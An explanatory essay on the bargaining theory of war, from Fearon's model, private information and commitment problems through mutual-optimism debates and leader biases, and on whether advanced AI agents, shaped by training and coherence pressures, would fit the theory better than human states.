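# Does the bargaining theory of war fit advanced AI agents better than it fits humans?

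## What does the bargaining theory of war say, and what does it assume?

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failure to reach or keep a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. It builds on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described most conflicts as bargaining situations in which the parties compete over shares but have a common interest in avoiding the damage. Most later work starts from the version that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

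Scholars developed the theory to explain wars between states and, later, civil wars. More recently, some researchers have applied it to AI systems. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given, and has then been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running code, sending a message or making an offer, then receives the result and chooses the next action. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, language models play a game in which each agent chooses in every period between "attack" and "do nothing", and the first attack ends the game. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation,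 Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, considers future AI systems so powerful that a failed negotiation between them could be catastrophic.

Between AI agents, "war" stands for any costly conflict, meaning an outcome that is worse for every party than some other available outcome. It need not involve armies. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, uses the same idea in the series of posts that includes *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) A lawsuit that uses up much of the sum in dispute is also a costly conflict, and Fearon notes that his analysis parallels economists' work on why some legal disputes go to trial when the parties could have settled.

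Whether the theory describes AI agents well is a separate question from whether such agents would be peaceful. The theory explains how rational parties come to fight, so agents could fit it well and still fight.

### The puzzle and the basic model

Wars are destructive, yet they recur. Fearon sorts the usual explanations into three kinds. Leaders may be irrational and ignore the harm. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Or rational leaders who weigh the benefits against the harm may still fight. He addresses only the third kind, and finds that most existing accounts of it leave out the essential step.

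An explanation of war between rational parties has to identify what stopped them from reaching a settlement that would have saved the lives and money lost in fighting. A common explanation is that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, but even then they could have agreed in advance on a division that matched their prospects in the war. The absence of a world government is also not a sufficient explanation, at least as scholars usually put the point. It means that nothing stops states from using force, but it doesn't explain why they would choose force over a settlement that avoids those losses.

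The model behind this argument is small. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, B wins it with probability 1 − p, and each pays a cost. The cost is in units of utility, the scale on which a party ranks outcomes, and so it is relative to what is at stake. A side that cares little about the prize has a high cost in this sense even if the war would do it little physical harm. For parties who value the prize in proportion to their share of it:

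- A's value for war is p − (A's cost).
- B's value for war is (1 − p) − (B's cost).

If A's probability of winning, p, is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will therefore accept any share of at least 0.5, and B will let A have up to 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good for both sides as fighting, and these divisions form the bargaining range. At a split of 0.6 to 0.4, each side is 0.1 better off than it could expect to be after a war.

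In general, the bargaining range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost, so its width is the sum of the two costs. As long as fighting costs anything, both sides prefer some settlement to war. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, draws out some less obvious consequences. Such a settlement exists however the prize is divided at the start. If A held 0.9 of the prize, B would rather fight than accept that division, but A would rather hand over 0.2 than fight, so the border moves without a war. Even a side that is certain to lose has some bargaining power. If p = 1 and fighting costs A 0.1, A would accept 0.9 of the prize, because winning all of it in a war would also leave A with 0.9 after costs.

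Where in the range the parties settle depends on how they bargain. In the simplest procedure, A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A knows B's cost of fighting, A demands 0.7. This leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting, and by convention the model has B accept. A great imbalance of power, or hard bargaining, therefore makes the settlement lopsided but does not cause war.

### How private information leads to war

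Now suppose only B knows its cost of fighting, which is 0.1 with probability q and 0.3 otherwise. If the cost is 0.3, war is worth 0.1 to B, so B would let A have as much as 0.9. A's best demand is either 0.7, which B would accept at either cost, or 0.9, which B would accept only if its cost is 0.3.

| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.1 (probability q) | If B's cost is 0.3 (probability 1 − q) | A's average result |
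|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | B fights, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.4q |

The higher demand yields 0.9 − 0.4q on average, which exceeds the safe 0.7 whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.3, it yields 0.78 on average but carries a 30% chance of war.

War can happen here without either side making a mistake. If it comes, both sides can see afterwards that a split of 0.6 to 0.4 would have been better for each, but A's gamble was still the right choice given what A knew. Even if A fitted the theory perfectly, it would end up at war three times in ten. Compared with the safe demand, the gamble gains A 0.08 on average and loses B 0.14, so it leaves the two worse off in total. If A's own cost of fighting were 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would gain from the higher demand only if q were below one third. Fearon proves a more general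 version, in which B's cost can fall anywhere in a range, and shows that when A's own cost is small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

B cannot convince A of its cost just by announcing it, because B would claim a low cost whether or not it had one. If A lowered its demand to 0.7 on hearing that B's cost was 0.1, a B whose cost was really 0.3 would also claim 0.1, and would keep 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1. Fearon proves that when announcements carry no penalty, and A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces and the risk of war does not change. He illustrates this with an example from July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning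 had little effect in Berlin.

An announcement carries information only if it imposes a burden or risk that a less determined party would not accept. Mobilising troops can meet that test, but partly by creating a real danger of war, so signals of this kind do not remove the danger and can increase it.

Secrets and the way the parties bargain can both contribute to the danger of war, and *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, shows that how much each contributes depends on what the secret is about. In the example above, a mediator could propose a split of 0.6 to 0.4. Both sides would accept, because A prefers that split to war and so does B, whichever cost it has. The 30% risk arose because B had a secret and A could also make a final demand.

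No such remedy exists in general when the secret concerns military strength. Suppose that both costs are still 0.1, that B would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and that A sees a 0.3 chance that B is strong. A strong B will not settle for less than 0.7. If B could get 0.7 just by claiming to be strong, a weak B would claim it too, and A would always be left with 0.3. A would refuse, because it can expect 0.38 from fighting. Any procedure that A, a strong B and a weak B would all accept must therefore attach some risk of war to the claim of strength, so that a weak B does not make it. With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's formula puts the chance of war at about 11% or more, however the parties negotiate and even if they can sign a binding treaty. This result assumes that B cannot prove how strong it is.

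### Commitment problems and indivisible stakes

War can also happen between parties who have no secrets from each other, if one of them cannot be trusted to keep a settlement later. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

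An advantage to striking first puts states in the same position. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if A attacks first and 0.45 if B does, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A will hold back only if it gets a share of at least 0.65, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Both would still prefer some splits to a war in which neither had the first-strike advantage, but neither would have reason to honour them. The case that has attracted most attention is a coming shift in power, where the side that will be stronger next year cannot commit today to keeping its demands modest.

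Fearon lists indivisible stakes as a third possible cause of war but doubts it. Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. For example, the dispute before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon answers that most disputes involve many issues and that parties can usually add money or concessions on other issues, so the question is what prevents them from doing so.

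Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war, because war is itself a lottery for the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and can't be divided. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If they draw lots at the same odds instead, the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both do better than they would by fighting. But they may have no assurance that the loser of the draw will hand over the prize. Powell compares this with binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is worth little if the loser can go to court anyway. He therefore recognizes two rationalist explanations of war, private information and commitment problems.

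The argument seems right to the extent that the parties care only about who gets the prize. Baliga and Sjöström add that pride or ideology can rule out settling a dispute by coin toss, which seems plausible for a holy site. Clifton adapts the lottery into what he calls simulated conflict, in which the parties agree on a war simulator they both trust, run it, and allocate the prize according to the result.

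### What the theory assumes

Fearon concedes in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, but he keeps the shorter label because this one is cumbersome. The theory depends mainly on five assumptions.

- Each side is a unitary actor, a party that one can treat as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. The model gives A one cost of fighting. If the people who decide on war profit from it and others pay, the cost to the country is the wrong number to put in.
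- Each side is an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that ranks options by the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A's comparison of 0.78 with a safe 0.7 is a calculation of this kind. The assumption leaves open what a party values. Spite is compatible with it, although the model separately takes fighting to be costly for both sides, and a party that enjoyed the other's losses enough would violate that.
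- Each side is neutral or averse to risk: it likes a certain 0.6 of the prize at least as well as a 60% chance of all of it. Aversion to risk widens the bargaining range, and a strong taste for gambles can leave no fixed division that beats war (though Powell's costless lottery still would).
- The parties share an understanding of the game. They agree on who can do what, in what order, and on what each outcome is worth. Where B has a secret, both know what the possible secrets are and how likely A thinks each one is.
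- They play in equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. A's demand of 0.9 makes sense only because A expects a B with high costs to swallow an offer of 0.1, which is a short piece of backward induction (solving a game from its last move to its first). If that B fought out of resentment, A's arithmetic would be wrong.

By the usual standard, which Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, two rational parties with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win a war. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that military analysts on two sides could study identical facts and disagree because wars are complicated. But he classes such disagreement as bounded rationality, meaning reasoning that falls short because the problem is too hard for the reasoner, and so places it outside the rationalist theory.

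Not every conclusion needs all five assumptions. A bargaining range exists if war is costly to both parties, neither likes gambling too much, the prize is divisible, and there is a true probability of victory, even if both sides have it wrong. Predicting what the parties will demand and how often they will fight also requires the two assumptions about shared understanding and equilibrium. An agent could easily satisfy the conditions for a bargaining range but not the full set of assumptions.

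The standard model also makes simplifying assumptions that scholars have since relaxed. Those listed by Baliga and Sjöström include that a war ends the game and that there is no trade-off between spending on arms and spending on other things.

### Three meanings of "fit"

Whether the theory fits a class of agents can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

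Behavioural fit, the most demanding kind, requires agents to do what the equilibrium prescribes. In the example, that means demanding 0.9 when q is below one half and 0.7 when it is above, and accepting or fighting according to their true costs. An experimenter who sets the costs and probabilities can check this directly. Clifton cautions that AI systems will not necessarily behave this way, because a system that emerged from an evolutionary training process might follow a messy set of decision rules that no utility function captures well.

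The theory is complete for a class of agents if every costly conflict between them has a cause on the theory's list. Agents can bargain rather badly and still meet this condition, as long as they fight only because of a secret or a promise that nobody could trust. Fearon holds that there are essentially two causes for rational unitary actors, but others have added to the list. Slantchev points out that peace may be expensive too. If deterring the other side requires a large army forever, one war to remove the threat can cost less. Powell describes the same mechanism.

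Baliga and Sjöström analyse incompatible commitments, in which each side binds itself to a demand without knowing the other's, and the demands cannot all be met. In their model the parties have no private information. Each can try to lock itself into a demand, by occupying territory for example, and both will try if the attempt requires few enough resources. War follows when both succeed, so if each attempt succeeds half the time, there is war a quarter of the time. This is nearly the reverse of a commitment problem in Fearon's sense, because the parties fight as a result of binding themselves too well. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the opening post of its series on AGI conflict, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives its own breakdown of the causes of conflict between rational agents, which it believes is exhaustive. Any such claim depends on what "rational"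 means, since a list that is complete for agents that satisfy the assumptions can still have large gaps for other agents.

Explanatory fit is whether the listed causes account for the particular conflicts that actually happen. This is hard to establish because the causes are nearly always present. States keep secrets from each other all the time and are mostly at peace. Fearon accepts that constant features like this cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not, and Powell complains that explanations from private information give a "bizarre" reading of some wars. The same difficulty would arise with AI agents. Suppose two purchasing agents fail to agree on a price, and both principals lose a sale they wanted. The logs show that one agent misread the currency and that both would otherwise have settled on the first offer. Private information is available as an explanation,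 because each agent had a hidden limit, but those limits did not cause the failure.

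## How well does the theory explain wars between humans?

Political scientists have applied the bargaining theory of war to human wars for about thirty years, and it has explained general patterns better than particular wars. The theory is highly regarded in the field. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) compare its arrival to the Copernican revolution, though on a smaller scale. As confirmation, they cite its replacement of the older view in widely used textbooks, and the one they name was co-written by Lake. Lake has also written a detailed account of where the theory fails.

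### Patterns that older accounts left unexplained

Older accounts explained a war by finding a motive for it, such as Hitler's desire for territory in eastern Europe. Lake and Wan object that wars are rare even though motives for them are common, so a motive alone cannot explain why one quarrel ends in war and another in a treaty. In *When Everyone Loses*, Lake (2025) gives the example of Britain and the United States, which both prepared to fight over the Oregon Territory in the nineteenth century but divided it instead.

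Bargaining theorists study a war by looking for what prevented a compromise. This approach has helped them explain the long peace between democracies, which older accounts explained by adding special factors such as shared norms. The newer explanation is that democracies conduct their politics in the open, so a rival can see more of their strength and resolve. Scholars have also used the theory to study civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism in the same terms as wars between states.

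Perhaps the most useful extension concerns how wars end. A war caused by a secret should be short, because fighting should reveal the secret, while a war caused by distrust should go on until one side wins or an outsider enforces a deal. Lake's example of a war caused by a secret is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States could not tell Iraq that it planned to attack from the flank without ruining the plan, and once it attacked, the war was over in a hundred hours. In civil wars, a settlement requires the rebels to disarm, after which they cannot trust the government to honour it. Lake cites the political scientist Barbara Walter's finding that civil wars most often end in victory for one side.

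This seems to be better evidence for the theory than the democratic peace is, because it links the cause of a war to the war's length, which outsiders can observe. Scholars already knew that democracies rarely fight each other when they proposed the bargaining explanation, and shared norms remain a rival explanation.

### Why particular wars are hard to predict

To check whether states behave as the theory predicts, a researcher would have to know each side's costs of fighting, its chances of winning and what it believed about the other side. Governments have good reason to hide all of these.

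Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that poor data are not the only reason it is hard to explain why some crises end in war and others do not. If two governments know about a factor that makes war more likely, they will adjust their demands to allow for it, and it will no longer lead to war. A factor they do not know about cannot influence their demands. Gartzke concludes that the crises that end in war differ from the rest in ways that nobody involved could know in advance. In a statistical model, these differences fall into the error term, the part of the outcome that the measured variables leave unexplained. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

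Gartzke supports the argument with a numerical version of Fearon's model. Two states, A and B, dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20. It would cost B some amount between zero and an upper limit, C, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows the amount. A makes one final demand. He calculated that war follows half the time, whatever C is.

Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, found a mistake in this calculation. A also loses $20 if B refuses, so it asks for less than Gartzke had assumed, and the chance of war is 1/2 − 10/C, where C is the highest B's cost could be. That chance is 30% if C is $50, 10% if C is $25, and zero if C is $20.

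The correction weakens the original argument in one respect. Bargaining does not cancel out every factor known to both states, because A's cost is known to both and still affects the chance of war. The correction also undermines Gartzke's proposed test, which was to collect many crises that met the theory's conditions and see whether about half ended in war. Under the correct formula, the expected share depends on costs that researchers cannot measure well, so there is no single figure to look for.

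Case studies do no better, because the theory predicts that some crises will meet every condition for war and still end peacefully. Such a crisis therefore does not count against it. Gartzke concludes that rationalist theories predict peace better than war. They can identify the many pairs of states that have no quarrel or no means of fighting, but not which of the remaining pairs will fight.

All of this assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average. If leaders err in a consistent direction, an outsider who knows the direction can predict wars better than the leaders can. Gartzke takes this point from Fearon's doctoral thesis. So some of the unpredictability of war would be a sign that the parties were reasoning well.

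### Can rational parties both expect to win?

A popular explanation of war is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well by fighting. In the earlier example, A would win with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. If A believes its chance is 0.8, it will accept no less than 0.7 of the prize. If B believes its own chance is 0.5, it will let A have no more than 0.6. No division satisfies both, although the true bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. The theory's list of causes covers such a war only if rational parties could hold these beliefs.

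Fearon points in a footnote to a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved that rational parties cannot "agree to disagree". If they start from the same beliefs, and it is common knowledge that they are rational and what each one's estimate is, then their estimates must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, extend this reasoning to the decision to fight and illustrate it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Suppose both plan to play only on a 4 or higher. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, so she should wait for a 5. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only 6s, but two players with 6s would tie and still pay the fee,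 so neither ever plays.

A government on the eve of war is in a similar position, because the other side's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational parties if either can still choose to settle and both know that war is otherwise about to start. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore unwelcome evidence. It can fail if a leader rules out the true situation, or interprets evidence so inconsistently that they count one favourable possibility several times. In one of their examples, a country that is certain to lose puts its chance of winning at 60%, while its opponent puts its own at 57%.

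Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that this proof lets each side impose peace on the other, even on terms the other finds worse than war. They defend the standard model, in which one side makes a single final demand. In the earlier example, B would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. By their formula, A makes a demand that only a weak B would accept whenever A thinks the chance that B is strong is below two-thirds. War happens only if A is this optimistic and B is in fact strong, so war requires optimism on both sides.

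Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this answer. They argued that when B refuses, A learns that B is strong and would make a better offer if the model allowed more than one demand. Slantchev and Tarar respond that this depends on B having only two possible strengths. With three, A can still hope after a refusal that B is not the strongest it could be, and so withhold the offer that would guarantee peace. They also find that if A can always prevent war by prolonging the talks, A never concedes anything and B is stuck with terms worse than fighting, a result they call "silly".

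Fey and Ramsay disagree with Slantchev and Tarar less than the tone of their debate suggests. Fey and Ramsay accept that private information can lead to war when one party gambles on a high demand. Slantchev and Tarar agree that optimism can lead to war only through behaviour like this, and they count the gamble as part of mutual optimism. Neither account supports the popular story in which two governments each compare the armies, expect to win, and learn nothing from the other's readiness to fight. That story requires faulty reasoning or different beliefs from the start.

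Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, thinks it is normal for people to start with different beliefs, an objection he first made in 2000. He observes that thoughtful experts with identical information routinely disagree about what will happen because they have different models of how world politics works. He traces the opposite assumption to rational expectations, an approach in economics that Thomas Sargent summed up by saying that "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model". Kirshner also argues that nobody can calculate the odds of a war the way anyone can calculate that the chance of rolling a five with two dice is about 11%.

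Kirshner seems right about how experts behave, and Fearon largely concedes the point but classifies such disagreement as bounded rationality. The label matters less than it may appear, because Fey and Ramsay prove that any game between parties who start with the same beliefs but process information badly is strategically equivalent to one between parties who process it perfectly but start with different beliefs, and vice versa. Under either label, such disagreement is probably a common cause of war among humans, and a list of only private information and commitment problems leaves it out.

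### The theory applied to Iraq

*Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010) assesses how well the theory explains the 2003 Iraq War. Lake finds that it correctly draws attention to a commitment problem between the United States and Iraq. But the reasons the two governments could not solve that problem lie outside the theory: the Bush administration already believed that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send accurate signals to several audiences at once. In Lake's view, private information was not an important obstacle, and both governments were badly mistaken because of their own "self-deluding beliefs." He adds that the theory ignores domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after a war, both of which contributed to the Iraq War.

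The political scientists Debs and Monteiro disagree, arguing that a strictly rationalist theory of power shifts and uncertainty can account for the invasion without any misperception. In a response on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake wrote that he and they agree far more than they disagree. He said they had turned his commitment problem into a problem of asymmetric information by including the decision to invest in new weapons in their model. So even for a recent and well-documented war, specialists have not settled which of the theory's causes was at work, or whether those causes were enough to explain it.

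### Biased leaders

Lake's self-deluding governments are an example of the failing that critics most often blame for the misfit. The best-known list of the biases involved comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who published it in the essay *Why Hawks Win* in 2007 and expanded it in the chapter *Hawkish Biases* in 2009. They went through the biases that decades of psychological research had documented and concluded that these overwhelmingly favour hawks, the advisers who are readier to use force and slower to make concessions. The main ones are:

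- Positive illusions: people overrate their own abilities and prospects.
- Illusion of control: people overestimate how far their own actions determine the outcome.
- Fundamental attribution error: people put an opponent's behaviour down to its character and overlook the pressures on it.
- Illusion of transparency: people think that their own intentions are more obvious to others than they are.
- Loss aversion: people mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain, so each side feels that it is conceding more than it receives.
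- Risk-seeking in losses: people who face a sure loss will often take a gamble that might avoid it, even one that is worse on average.
- Reactive devaluation: people value a proposal less because the other side made it.

Several of these biases change the numbers in the model directly. Positive illusions could produce the beliefs of 0.8 and 0.5 in the example above. Reactive devaluation, in which B thinks less of any offer because it comes from A, could lead B to refuse 0.4 of the prize even though war is worth only 0.3 to it.

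Kahneman and Renshon conclude that hawks win more arguments than they should, not that hawks are always wrong. The list also calls for some caution, because most of the underlying experiments tested ordinary people on small decisions, and researchers must largely infer how strong these biases are in heads of government. Loss aversion could also restrain a leader who thinks mainly of the losses a war would bring. Labour disputes are far more common than wars, which makes it easier to study whether experience weakens such biases.

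### Divided states

The other common diagnosis is that states are not unitary actors. Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because others will bear the costs, although his first footnote calls this mechanism "very important empirically". Lake and Wan report that many later scholars took up the subject. These scholars still assumed that leaders are rational, and looked at what each leader personally stood to gain. An unpopular leader, for example, may gamble on a war because victory could save his position.

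In the basic model, if A's leader bears none of the costs of war, war is worth 0.6 to him instead of 0.5, and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.7. Some range remains because B still wants to avoid its own costs. The range closes only if the leader also gains more than 0.1 from the war itself. Jackson and Morelli describe roughly this kind of leader in their model of biased decision-makers. A war started by such a leader is hardly a failure of bargaining between the people who decide, because he expects to do better by fighting than from any settlement the other side would accept.

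A state can also fail to act on what its own officials know. Lake says that Israeli intelligence uncovered the plan for Hamas's October 2023 attack, and that the warning went up several levels of the bureaucracy before officials dismissed it as implausible. He treats the attack as a case of private information, because Hamas could not reveal its new capabilities without losing the use of them. But Israel already knew part of what Hamas was hiding, and a single decision-maker with all of Israel's information might have acted on the warning.

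### What would follow from removing these failings

If bias and divided government cause the mismatch between the theory and human wars, parties free of both should fit the theory better. Their demands should be closer to the equilibrium, and when they do fight, it should more often be because one side has private information or cannot make a promise the other would trust.

Unbiased decision-makers would not necessarily fight less. In the earlier example, an expected-utility maximiser demands 0.9 of the prize and accepts a 30% risk of war, whereas a timid leader might make the safe demand of 0.7 and keep the peace. But if both sides' optimism had closed the bargaining range, accurate beliefs would reopen it. The net effect depends on whether errors that prevent wars are more common than errors that cause them. If Kahneman and Renshon are right that most biases favour hawks, removing those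 biases should reduce the number of wars.

If the theory fits poorly because outsiders cannot observe the parties' private information, removing these failings would not improve the fit. Perfectly rational parties would still take risks without knowing each other's private information, and an observer who lacked that information would still be unable to tell which crises would end in war. The parties might be following the theory exactly without any outsider being able to confirm it.

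Kirshner's objection raises the further difficulty that parties who reasoned without error from different models of the world could still disagree about who would win, and go to war as a result. To prevent that, they would need to share their starting beliefs as well as reason well.

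## Why might the theory fit advanced AI agents better?

The argument that the theory will fit advanced AI agents better runs as follows:

1. The bargaining theory of war describes rational, unitary actors.
2. Human leaders and states depart from that description in known ways, and these departures explain much of the theory's poor fit.
3. Advanced AI agents will depart from it less.
4. So the theory will describe conflicts between advanced AI agents better than it describes wars between humans.

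Fearon limited his explanations to rational unitary actors. Kahneman and Renshon's list of biases and Lake's account of the Iraq War suggest that governments don't always fit this description. Gartzke's work limits this second point, because part of the theory's poor fit comes from what outsiders cannot observe. If researchers can read an AI agent's instructions and logs, they can test the theory on it more easily than on a government, even if the agent is no more rational.

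The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is an old idea. In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, Varian (1995) accepted the criticism that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of people, but suggested that this view may suit software agents, which presumably compute much better than people. Twenty years later, Harvard's engineering school introduced a paper by computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman with the line "Humans may not always make rational decisions, but well-conceived algorithms do."

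A program that calculates perfectly can still bargain badly if it is not "well-conceived". Varian describes a selling program that is given the lowest price its owner will take, keeps that price secret, and accepts any offer above it. A buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the program accepts, paying barely more than the minimum.

The third premise therefore needs support beyond computing power, and training may provide it. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.3 to B when B's cost of fighting is 0.1. An agent in B's place that refused 0.4 out of resentment would score 0.1 less on average than one that accepted, so training should gradually remove the resentment. Few heads of government fight enough wars to have their behaviour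 corrected in this way.

Competition may have the same effect, since a firm will probably replace a purchasing agent that its suppliers can reliably cheat. Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, describes these pressures and adds that AI systems will probably help make their successors more competent. But he rejects the strong conclusion that others have drawn from such pressures.

### How a money pump works

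That conclusion comes from coherence arguments, according to which an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid certain losses. These arguments concern only whether an agent is rational, not whether it is a single actor.

Suppose an agent prefers a port to a mine, the mine to a fishing ground, and the fishing ground to the port. It starts with the port and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers.

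1. A trader offers the fishing ground in return for the port and $1, and the agent accepts.
2. The trader offers the mine in return for the fishing ground and $1, and the agent accepts.
3. The trader offers the port in return for the mine and $1, and the agent accepts.

The agent has its port back and is $3 poorer, even though it preferred each trade to keeping what it had. The trader can now repeat the trades. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.

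Circular preferences break one of four conditions, or axioms, in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the two gambles are otherwise identical.
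- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

According to the theorem, an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy all four. The coherence argument is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences violate any of these, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not be exploitable. If this is right, an advanced agent in A's position will weigh a risky demand against a safe one as A did when it compared 0.78 with 0.7.

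### Can a capable agent do without a utility function?

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) reviews the theorems that supporters of the argument cite and finds that none of them shows what the argument needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that leave an agent needlessly worse off, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

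Thornley therefore concentrates on completeness. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

Such an agent can face a money pump too. Suppose it has a gap between the port and the mine, and taking $1 away from the port doesn't close the gap. The agent might swap the port for the mine, and then the mine for the port minus $1, which is worse than what it had at the start. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the port, it would turn down the port minus $1 and keep the mine. If the agent knows which offers are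 coming, can reason backward from them and has transitive strict preferences, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without making it act against a preference.

With a gap of this kind, a bargaining range would still exist, as the theory predicts, but the theory could not predict the demands. Suppose A prefers any share above 0.55 to war, prefers war to any share below 0.45, and has a gap in between. Both sides would still rather accept any split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.7 than fight. But there is no exact share at which A would start to fight, so B cannot work out the least it has to offer.

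Bales also finds a weakness in the argument for continuity. Suppose A will not accept even a tiny chance of war if a safe settlement is available. If there is one chance in a thousand that B's cost is low, demanding 0.9 yields almost 0.9 on average, yet A still asks for 0.7. This violates continuity, but nobody can use it to impose a sure loss on A. At worst, A gives up a fixed amount to avoid a tiny risk. Such an agent would fit the theory badly, and in this example it would never go to war.

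Bales also doubts that capable agents will always avoid exploitation. Majority voting can give a company's board circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular, and companies survive this. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Swindlers mostly rely on false information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent from that. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, and the effort of making an agent fully coherent could go into something more useful, such as improving its understanding of financial markets.

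Another of his objections, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, seems the most serious for the bargaining theory. The agent that paid $3 to get its port back may have valued the fishing ground most on Monday, the mine most on Tuesday and the port most on Wednesday. Learning that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore uninformative unless we also know something about what it values. Coherence arguments do not show that agents will find fighting costly or lack a strong taste for gambles, both of which the bargaining theory requires.

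Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, defend the claim that agents face pressure towards complete preferences. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes any change to anchovy, and David vetoes any change away from it. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

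Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, which can differ between them. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, they will get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have a reason to close them and become utility maximisers. They present the argument as informal, and it assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about future offers.

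Thornley replied in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post that an agent that foresees the offer of pepperoni can accept anchovy first and swap again later, so it gains nothing by closing the gap. An agent that doesn't foresee the offer won't notice what it has missed, so it has no reason to change. But Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer or the training process might close a short-sighted agent's gaps. This matters for the third premise, which requires only that the gaps be closed, however that happens.

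The two sides disagree less than the title of Thornley's post suggests. A critic replied with a short proof that an agent has no circular preferences if it puts a price on every swap and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no circular preferences falls far short of maximising expected utility. The two also agreed that coherence alone cannot show that an AI will have goals at all. Grace (2021) defends the more modest claim in her title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Bales similarly expects pressure towards approximate expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations that an agent often meets and where others might actually exploit it.

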